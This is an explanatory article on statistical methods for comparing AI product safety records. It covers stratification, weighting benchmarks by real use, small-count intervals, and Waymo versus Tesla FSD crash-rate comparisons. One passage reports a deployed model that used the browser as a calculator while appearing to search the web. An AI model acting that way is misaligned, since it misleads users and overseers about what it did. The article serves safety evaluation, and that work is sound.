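For AI systems, differences in task difficulty are probably the hardest to record. Two chatbots may each have a stratum called "medical questions", but one receives questions about colds and the other about chemotherapy. In the original example, N's rate on hard tasks is 1.4 times B's. If N's hard tasks were also 1.4 times as dangerous as B's, for reasons the label does not capture, the systems would be equally good at them. But a narrow product more often gets the milder cases, which would make the true gap wider than the table shows. Having the same reviewers grade a sample of both systems' tasks for difficulty, without knowing which system handled them, would help show which system's tasks are harder.

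Users can also differ within a stratum. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a population whose members become more active. Weighting by fixed attributes such as age corrects for changes in who the users are, but not for changes in how similar users behave. For example, one chatbot's teenage users may match a rival's in age and country but spend many more hours at night talking to the chatbot.

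Autopilot's record has the same problem within a single road type. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, which are riskier moments, and that some driving features do not work in rain or snow. Both factors would leave Autopilot with the easier freeway miles. Tesla counted a crash against Autopilot if the driver had switched it off less than five seconds before impact, but this does not correct for the difference in driving conditions.

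Analysts have to decide which variables are worth collecting. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, proposes breaking down automated vehicles' outcomes by the variables that affect their exposure to risk. TRL weighs the value of each variable against how easy the data is to get. Lin and colleagues point to RAVE, a checklist for studies of automated driving that recommends accounting for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers, for instance, adjust for location, and some also adjust for time of day.

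### When not to stratify

The same numbers in the first table can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose N and B are chatbots that each hold a million conversations with distressed users, assigned at random. The columns now count conversations that stayed calm and conversations that escalated into a crisis, instead of easy and hard tasks. N kept 900,000 conversations calm, while B kept only 200,000 calm.

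N still has the higher rate in both columns. This may be because only the most difficult conversations escalate with N, while many moderately difficult ones that would have escalated with B stay in N's calm column and raise the rate there. Comparing the chatbots column by column would leave out the 700,000 escalations that N prevented. Here the overall rates are the right comparison, and N is safer, at 14.2 against 41 for B.

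*Causal inference*, a discussion of a textbook on the subject, describes the same reversal in a drug trial. The drug appears to reduce survival overall but improve it within each of two groups. If the groups are men and women, the results within the groups are correct. If the groups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the overall result is correct.

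Simpson made this point in his 1951 paper with a pack of cards that a baby had played with. The baby preferred red cards and court cards (kings, queens and jacks), so these became dirtier. Colour and court status are therefore related among the clean cards and among the dirty cards, although they are unrelated in the full pack. Keiding and Clayton draw the lesson that, when estimating a treatment's effect, an analyst may hold constant the causes of the outcome but not its effects.

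An analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone which case applies. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) describes the paradox as a problem of choosing what to adjust for, and warns against using statistical criteria to make that choice. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) also treats it as a causal problem. The analyst has to know how the third variable came about.

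As a practical test, a variable is safe to stratify by if the system could not have changed it. A car's software does not change the weather, and a chatbot does not change its user's age or first message. Impact speed, conversation length and whether a human took over all depend partly on what the system did. To separate easy conversations from hard ones, an analyst should therefore classify them by their opening messages, not by how they turned out.

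For some variables, it is harder to decide whether to adjust. Adjusting for road type seems appropriate in the Autopilot study, since a driver normally reaches the freeway before switching Autopilot on. But if owning Autopilot persuades people to take the freeway instead of a back road, part of the difference in roads is a benefit of the product, and adjusting for road type removes that benefit from the estimate. *Causal Confirmation Measures* also notes that some variables can be interpreted either way, and that the estimated effect depends on the interpretation.

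Even when the causal order is clear, the right figure depends on the question. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the country affects the age of confirmed cases, which affects deaths. Under that assumption, the difference in overall death rates is the total effect of being in Italy instead of China. Applying Italy's age-specific rates to China's patients instead tests whether Italy's approach would have done better with the same patients. For AI products, the total effect corresponds to the harm a product causes in its present form, and the age-adjusted comparison corresponds to comparing how safely systems do the same work.

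### Weighting benchmarks by real use

A safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts, also has a mix of use, except that its designers chose it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and propose weighting the failure rate in each category by how often real users make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

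The paper illustrates this with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The results below for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, use the figures in the paper's appendix because a table in its main text swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content.

| Category | Test prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
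|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model's failure rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but it would produce almost ten times as many failures involving sexual content because users ask for it far more often.

Yu and colleagues write that this weighting preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, since every model's failure rate has the same multiplier, but it can fail when someone adds the categories together. Two of the models in their data show this:

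| Share of prompts not refused | Self-harm | Hate and toxicity | Violence and extremism | Sexual content | Average, equal weights | Average, WildChat weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.2% | 9.0% | 17.2% | 31.2% | 14.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 10.0% | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 17.1% | 19.8% |

Claude 3 Opus does better in three of the four categories and on the simple average, but Llama does better when the categories are weighted by their share of WildChat queries. Sexual content makes up 86% of the WildChat queries in these categories. The two models would tie if sexual content made up about 28% and the other three categories kept their relative sizes. A company choosing a model for schoolchildren would expect a different mix from WildChat's and might rank the models differently.

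These frequencies measure how often a model complies, not how severe the result is. Yu and colleagues warn that a model that fails twice as often on extremist prompts could cause much more than twice the harm. One failure involving self-harm could also matter more than many involving sexual content, so a buyer may want to weight by severity as well.

The test prompts may also be harder than real requests in the same category, which would make the calibrated frequencies too high. Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm estimates have the same weakness.

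Researchers can also weight results by the size of each product's audience. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5 in scenarios involving suicide attempts, although both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of tests. They assume that ChatGPT accounts for 59% of platform use and Claude for 3%, so the multiple mostly reflects the number of teenagers using each product. The estimate may help a health agency decide where to act first, but a parent cannot use it to judge which chatbot is safer.

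An evaluator who can see real conversations does not need to assign weights to categories. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. The sample already has the real mix of topics, users and difficulty for the traffic it covers, which excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files.

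The researchers checked these forecasts against what happened after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test using prompts that had caused trouble before. The size of the rate was harder to predict. Forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and one was off by a factor of 21. In that case, the method predicted that 1.7 of every 100,000 replies would involve using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, but 35.2 did.

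A mismatch in the mix of conversations was not the main cause of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of this mismatch from the effect of differences between the test environment and the live product, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4, the latest model they studied, would have been about 2.5-fold. Matching the mix is therefore necessary but does not guarantee an accurate rate.

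Outsiders can repeat the exercise with WildChat, though less accurately. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and forecasts based on them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average. The forecasts were right about which of two models showed less of a given type of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the data is public, an evaluator can give the same conversations to models from competing companies, so that the mix of use is identical.

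A representative sample contains few rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to match the real mix of conversations.

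## What small counts and clean records can show

Waymo's 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles are partly due to luck. An identical fleet on the same roads could easily have had 55 or 75. Luck plays a much larger part in a record with two incidents, and a record with none may be very weak evidence of safety.

### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually model counts of rare incidents with the Poisson distribution. If μ is the expected number of incidents (the true rate multiplied by the exposure), the chance of seeing exactly k is:

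P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

The Poisson model assumes that incidents happen independently and one at a time, and that the true rate doesn't vary unpredictably. Rates can still differ between easy and hard tasks, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson.

An exact 95% interval contains every expected count that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. For 64 crashes, it runs from about 49 to 82 crashes, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. If the true expected count were at the lower limit, 64 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, 64 or fewer would be equally rare.

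| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 16 | 9.1 to 26 |
| 64 | 49 to 82 |

The relative width of a 95% confidence interval for an incident rate depends on the number of incidents, regardless of the miles driven. For counts above about 30, the margin of error as a fraction of the rate is roughly 1.96 ÷ √(number of incidents), so an analyst needs about 96 incidents to estimate a rate to within 20%.

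An interval like this covers only chance. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles* (Dow, 2026) describes the 841 as injuries, but they are crashes in which someone was hurt. The estimate implies about 183 Waymo crashes where 1,024 were expected, and chance variation in the 183 gives an interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction. But Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74%, which is outside the interval.

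### Comparing two rates

When one crash count is much larger than the other, nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the smaller one. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's 64 crash involvements with 900,509 human ones, and their 95% interval puts Waymo's rate at 0.25 to 0.40 times the human rate. Treating the human rate as exact, and counting only the uncertainty in Waymo's 64 crashes, gives almost the same range. Waymo shows the same effect with its own 34 air bag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly narrows the interval.

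When two AI products both have small incident counts, an exact test can compare their rates by taking the total number of incidents as given. If the true rates are equal, the probability that any given incident is product A's equals A's share of the combined exposure. Suppose A has 4 incidents in a million tasks and B has 12 in a million. Under equal rates, this is like tossing a fair coin 16 times and getting only 4 heads. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens 7.7% of the time, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance even though B's rate is three times A's. With 8 incidents against 24, the probability falls to 0.7%.

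Reversing the calculation gives an interval for the ratio of the two rates. With 4 incidents against 12, A's rate could be anywhere from 92% lower than B's to 10% higher. Waymo uses this method for its percentage reductions.

### The rule of three

With no incidents, the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−μ). To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record over n units of exposure, set the chance of zero to 5%:

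e^(−rate × n) = 0.05

rate = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A product with no incidents in 200,000 tasks could therefore have a true rate as high as 1.5 per 100,000. A rival with 20 incidents in 2 million tasks has an observed rate of 1 per 100,000 and might well be safer. (The table's limit for zero is 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

The same rule applies to the 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles that Tesla described as free of "notable" incidents. Even if "notable" covered every crash that a person would report, the true rate of such crashes could be as high as 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS study.

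### No serious injuries in Atlanta

In June, Waymo (2026) reported its first results for Atlanta. Its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.2. But cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had a clean record about 30% of the time (e^(−1.2) = 0.30). By the rule of three, the true rate for Waymo's cars could have been more than twice the human rate.

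No result could have shown a significant improvement at that mileage, because even a perfect car would have had the same count of zero. The types of crash that happen more often were much more informative in Atlanta. Air bag crashes were 94% below the human benchmark and injury crashes 86% below, both statistically significant differences. Judging by the benchmarks in Waymo's next release, human drivers would have had about 15 air bag crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about five times in a million.

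By the end of June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and still had no serious-injury crash there. It had none in Austin or Los Angeles either, and the three clean records carry very different weight:

| | Miles driven | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, to March 2026 | 5.4 million | 1.2 | About 30% |
| Atlanta, to June 2026 | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |
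| Austin, to June 2026 | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| Los Angeles, to June 2026 | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |

The Los Angeles data are strong evidence of an improvement. The Austin result is borderline, since it is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but narrowly misses significance in a two-sided one. Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. One late report would matter a great deal in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had at most one serious crash 43% of the time.

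It also matters who chose the clean record and why. If a company operated in five cities, each with 1.2 serious crashes expected, there would be an 83% chance that at least one city had none, even if safety had not improved in any of them.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With F as the failure rate per mile and C as the confidence level, the answer is:

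miles = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of US human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 ÷ 1.09 is about 2.75 hundred million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to match the human rates for those events.

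Waymo's cars had driven just under 275 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At more than 4 million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo's record does include deaths, however. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a first fatal collision in January 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a second from that September, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and later died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, this one in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage covers. Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result.

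Against the national rate, one death raises the distance required from 275 million miles to 435 million, and two raise it to 578 million. But the national rate counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts the fatal crashes its cars were part of, whoever was at fault. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's first four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If they were involved in only the two known ones, the chance of so few at the human rate is 6%, and a third would raise it to 15%. The evidence leans in Waymo's favour but is inconclusive. The comparison is also rough, since the human rate leaves out Atlanta and isn't adjusted for where in each city Waymo drives.

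Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with a fatality rate close to the human one would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its rate could be estimated to within 20%. If the fleet's true rate were 20% lower than the human rate, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was lower. If the true rate were only 5% lower, it would take 215 billion.

Large improvements are much easier to detect. A fleet with a fatality rate 80% below the national one would have an 87% chance of recording two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles, which would be enough to demonstrate an improvement. At its present pace, Waymo could cover that distance by about the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock were right that test-driving before release could not settle whether a fleet is safer, but the miles driven by a large commercial fleet may settle it afterwards.

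### Thin strata and partial pooling

Dividing a record into strata leaves fewer incidents in each one. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit or were hit by cyclists 19% more often per mile than human-driven cars. That figure came from three crashes, and its interval ran from 62% less often to nearly four times as often. By June 2026, Waymo had 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, a somewhat different measure, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark. An analyst who tests 20 strata at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm even if no real differences exist.

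Partial pooling is a compromise between using each stratum's own rate and using the overall rate. It moves each stratum's estimate towards the average, and moves it furthest where the data are thinnest. A simple version for cities, with each city's crashes measured against the number expected at the human rate, is:

pooled ratio = (observed crashes + k × average ratio) ÷ (expected crashes + k)

The constant k sets how much weight the average gets. It should be small if cities' true ratios differ widely and large if they are similar. The following results use Teoh and colleagues' counts, an average ratio of 0.33 and k = 8, which amounts to assuming that most cities' true ratios lie within about 0.2 of the average.

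| | Observed crashes | Expected at the human rate | Separate ratio | Partially pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 130 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 1.03 | 0.47 |

Phoenix has so many crashes that pooling leaves its ratio unchanged. Pooling moves Austin from 3% worse than human drivers to 53% better. Austin's two crashes alone are compatible with anything from 87% better to almost four times as bad. Its pooled figure ranges from 32% better with k = 2 to 63% better with k = 30. Later data support the direction of the adjustment. By June 2026, Waymo's injury crashes in Austin were 84% below the human benchmark, about the same as its overall reduction of 82%.

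Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan argues similarly, though informally, in Waymo's June announcement that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Atlanta's clean record proves little on its own, but across all five areas Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 58.

Partial pooling assumes that the analyst has no advance reason to think any one stratum is different. If Austin had icy roads and the other cities did not, their records would be a poor guide to Austin. The assumption is most dangerous for strata with little data, because their estimates depend most on the other strata. If a chatbot had few teenage users, the estimate for teenagers would be based largely on adults and could miss a real problem among the teenagers.

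### Clusters and software updates

Copies of the same software can fail together, which violates the assumption that failures are independent. In April 2026, according to Understanding AI, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Clusters can also be small. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a November 2026 collision in Phoenix in which an oncoming car pushed one stopped Waymo into another. Waymo's rates count crashed vehicles, so that collision counts twice.

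Clustering makes intervals wider. If Waymo's 64 crashes had come in 16 independent groups of four, the interval would run from 37 to 104 crashes instead of 49 to 82. Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence. If incidents come in groups of four, the upper bound after no incidents in 200,000 tasks rises from 1.5 to 6 per 100,000. An analyst can check for clustering by testing whether weekly counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts, or by counting causes instead of incidents. Neither method can reveal the risk of a fleet-wide failure that hasn't happened yet. A thousand cars running the same software for a day provide a thousand car-days of exposure to ordinary crashes, but only one day of exposure to a central shutdown.

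Updates cause a different problem, because a record may include tasks done by versions no longer in use. If a product's 200,000 clean tasks were split equally across ten successive versions, the current version has completed only 20,000 of them, and its upper bound is 15 per 100,000. Carrying over some of the earlier evidence requires a prior belief about how much each update changed.

Waymo combines data from all its software versions, arguing that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power and that recent miles make up most of the total. Its successive data releases still allow a rough check of recent performance. Subtracting the March 2026 totals from the June ones leaves about 50.7 million miles, with roughly 28 injury crashes against 162 expected and no serious-injury crashes against 8 expected. That is an injury reduction of about 83% for those three months, so the overall figure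 doesn't seem to depend on old software. The differences are approximate because the published figures are rounded and Waymo may revise earlier cases. The three months may also cover more than one software version.

### Frequent events as stand-ins

Analysts can get an answer sooner by counting a more common event related to the rare one. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a system-safety mailing list reply to the RAND report, suggests judging driverless cars by crashes instead of deaths. Bishop argued that seat belts and air bags would still stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could supply enough data in a year.

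The method relies on an identity:

rate of severe events = rate of common events × share of common events that become severe

A comparison based on common events gives the right answer about severe ones only if the share of common events that turn out to be severe is the same on both sides. Waymo's air bag crashes, for example, are 82% below the human benchmark. If they led to serious injuries as often as human drivers' air bag crashes do, Waymo would have had 10 or 11 serious-injury crashes by June 2026, but it had about 3. The air bag comparison correctly indicated that Waymo had fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark but understated the difference, perhaps partly because some of the cars were empty.

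The more trivial an event is, the less reliably it predicts serious injuries. When every reported contact is counted, Waymo's crash rate is higher than the police-reported human rate, but its injury rate is far lower than that of human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. An analyst who used all these contacts to predict serious injuries would have wrongly ranked Waymo as worse than human drivers.

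Stand-ins also miss severe events whose causes differ from those of minor ones. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, which could cause serious crashes in a fleet with hardly any minor ones. A chatbot's small factual errors may not predict how it responds to a suicidal user, since the two kinds of failure can come from different parts of its training. Failures to recognize clear signs of distress would be a better stand-in, because they are more common than serious harm and could plausibly lead to it. Analysts would still have to check the link against actual cases of harm, which are usually too few to measure it precisely.

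## A worked comparison of driverless taxis and supervised driving software

Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, but only within the company's service areas in a few US cities. Tesla sells software called FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, which owners can switch on almost anywhere in North America and in several other countries. It is a Level 2 system, so the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Both companies publish crash rates as evidence that their product is safer than human driving. Comparing the safety of the two products with each other is harder.

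### A tempting sevenfold gap

The data best support comparing how often each product, as people use it today, has a serious crash per mile of city driving. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, so the comparison leaves out Tesla's freeway miles too. The closest match in severity is a crash that sets off an air bag in the company's own car. Waymo had about 0.05 of these per million miles through June 2026. The figure for FSD comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence dashboard that the company compiled to get FSD approved in Europe. Between January and October 2025, FSD had 240 "major collisions" in 706 million miles off the highway in North America, or 0.34 per million, about seven times Waymo's rate.

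Chance cannot explain the gap. Waymo's rate reflects about 13 crashes, and even the top of its 95% interval, 0.085 per million, is only a quarter of FSD's rate. The other steps of the comparison look like this:

| Step | Waymo | FSD (Supervised) | Do the two sides match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Crashes of the taxi service as it runs | Crashes with the software on and a driver watching | Yes, for the products as sold |
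| Incidents | Air bag fired in the Waymo | Air bag or other single-use restraint fired in the Tesla | Roughly |
| Exposure | Driverless miles on surface streets | Miles off the highway with FSD on | Yes |
| Mix of use | Miles by small area, plus one study by hour | Miles by road class only | No |
| Counts | About 13 | 240 | Enough on both sides |

A direct ranking of the products is impossible at the fourth step because Tesla doesn't publish FSD's miles by city, hour or weather, so nobody can adjust the two products' records to the same mix of driving. A ranking of the software fails earlier, when counting incidents, because the count excludes crashes that Tesla's drivers prevented.

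The missing adjustment could widen or narrow the gap. Waymo does much of its driving in dense districts and late at night, when people crash more, so matching on those conditions would probably widen it. But Tesla's miles off the highway include fast rural roads, where a collision is more likely to set off an air bag, and car models differ in how severe a crash must be to set one off. The evidence leans towards Waymo but doesn't show how large its advantage is.

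### Waymo against local drivers

Each company's comparison with human drivers is easier to judge separately. These are Waymo's latest rates per million miles, from 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas:

| | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
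| Air bag in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 12 air bag crashes with vehicles crossing its path at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 241, and no single-vehicle ones, compared with a prediction of 54. It had 34 front-to-rear collisions, only 41% fewer than the expected 57. Those counts include cases in which another driver ran into the Waymo.

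To build the benchmarks, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties it serves, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then applies direct standardisation, weighting small areas of each city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. The weighting matters most in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mainly because the human benchmarks differ.

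The IIHS study found a human injury-crash rate of only 1.27 in San Francisco. Adjusting for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, raises it to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference from Waymo's benchmark presumably comes from the weighting towards dense districts, though the two sources may also draw the city's boundaries differently. With 1.9 as the benchmark, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. That is still large, but the figure depends heavily on a model of where crashes happen.

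The benchmark also includes drivers of old cars without modern safety features. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile insurance study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, that tested how much this matters. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

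### Matching the hour and the city

Waymo's regular benchmarks adjust for place but not for time of day, because the public traffic data are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added hourly traffic data from the company Inrix. It compared 127 million driverless miles, through September 2025, with human driving in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

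Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People do only 1.5% of their driving in those hours, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, while Waymo's cars do about four times that share. Human drivers with the same mix of places, days and hours as Waymo would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average local driver. Compared with that higher benchmark, Waymo's rates were:

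| | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Air bag in any vehicle | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious injury or death | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Without matching, the reduction in injury crashes would still have been between 69% and 75%, so the adjustment accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage.

Waymo calculates that its cars avoided 359 injury crashes over the 127 million miles, 53% of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Drunk and tired drivers are part of the reason human crash rates rise at night, and whether they belong in the benchmark depends on the question. A city estimating the effect of replacing its night traffic with robotaxis should include them. A sober person choosing between driving home and taking a Waymo should expect a smaller benefit. Waymo says a benchmark of unimpaired drivers is hard to build because nobody knows how many miles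 they drive.

A second Waymo study covers fatal crashes among human drivers in the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A robotaxi fleet that matched the national average would have about three times the fatal-crash rate of local drivers in Boston, but about a third of the rate of local drivers in Memphis. Surface streets also had 2.3 times the fatal-crash rate of freeways.

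These findings matter even more for Tesla, whose customers drive everywhere. A national average could hide a good record in dangerous places or a poor one in safe places.

### Tesla's choice of baseline

Tesla's public safety report compares FSD with a "U.S. average". In November 2025 the company advertised seven times fewer major collisions, and by November 2026 the figure was nine, according to the blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Most of that multiple comes from the choice of baseline. The rates here are major collisions per million miles on all roads, and FSD's own rate is 0.20:

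| Baseline | Baseline rate | FSD by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 1.5 | 87% lower |
| Old Teslas without active safety features | 1.18 | 83% lower |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 0.51 | 61% lower |
| The same, adjusted to the same mix of roads | 0.51 (FSD becomes 0.26) | 48% lower |

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the US average as nearly 5 million major collisions in 3.3 trillion miles. The other rates are calculated from the counts on Tesla's dashboard for January to October 2025. The last row is needed because FSD did 63% of its miles on highways, compared with 46% for manual driving. Compared with manual driving in Teslas with similar safety features, FSD had about half as many major collisions per mile, rather than a seventh or a ninth.

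Tesla's method for calculating the US average has a serious mismatch. Tesla counts vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, then divides by the miles driven by all US vehicles. Tows are more common than air bag deployments, so this method gives human drivers a higher count than Tesla's own air bag definition would. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that Tesla could have used a federal category for air bag crashes instead.

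The size of FSD's advantage over human drivers depends on the benchmark used. Tesla puts the US average for roads other than highways at one major collision every 505,000 miles, or 1.98 per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for an air bag firing in the driver's own car is 1.06 per million miles, even though it gives extra weight to dense districts with high crash rates. Using 1.06 instead of 1.98 would shrink FSD's advantage off the highway from 83% to 68%. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's figure covers only its own service areas and Tesla's definition of a major collision also counts the deployment of other restraints.

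The national split between highways and other roads also depends on Tesla's own data. Federal data do not divide crashes the way Tesla does, so the company took the ratio from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the whole country. It estimated the US rate of minor collisions in the same way. If Tesla owners have unusually few crashes in cities, for example, the national figures will show the same pattern.

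The dashboard gives a better comparison because it separates four classes of road and uses the same sensors on both sides:

| Major collisions per million miles | FSD | Manual, with active safety features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collectors (busy local roads) | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

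FSD is ahead in every row, and all four differences are statistically significant. But Tesla says it cannot currently break down its fleet data by traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, such as how often a car turns across traffic. It calls the results observational associations and does not claim they estimate FSD's causal effect. Goodall's study of Autopilot is a reason to take that warning seriously, because adjusting for roads and drivers removed most of an apparent 43% advantage.

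Some of the missing variables could explain only part of the gap. If FSD never drove between midnight and 4 a.m., for example, its expected crash rate would fall by less than 10%, because people drive so little at those hours. To explain the whole gap, FSD's miles would have to be about half as risky as manual miles on the same class of road. That could happen if owners switch the software off in bad weather, in heavy traffic or at awkward junctions, or if the people who use it are unusually careful.

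The dashboard's lane-change results suggest that such selection is strong. FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while people driving similar cars had 528 in 106 million, so FSD's rate was 99% lower. Across all highway driving, FSD had only 52% fewer minor collisions. One plausible reason for the larger gap in lane changes is that drivers make the riskiest ones themselves.

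### More city miles, worse average

The overall rate for FSD can get worse even when the software performs exactly as before on every type of road. FSD has 0.118 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.340 elsewhere, so its overall rate rises as owners use it more in cities:

| Share of miles off the highway | Overall rate per million miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|
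| 31.7% (2024) | 0.188 | 5.3 million |
| 36.9% (2025) | 0.200 | 5.0 million |
| 42% (October 2026 report, according to Motorhead) | 0.211 | 4.7 million |

The rate rises by 12% from top to bottom only because of where people drive. The first two shares cover January to October of each year and match Tesla's dashboard, which shows 38.4% for October 2025 alone. The dashboard's data end that month, so they can't be used to check the 42%.

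This shift has already hidden some improvement. FSD's overall rate fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025, but it would have fallen by 26% if the mix of roads had stayed as it was in 2024. Tesla credits a major software release at the end of 2024 for the move into cities.

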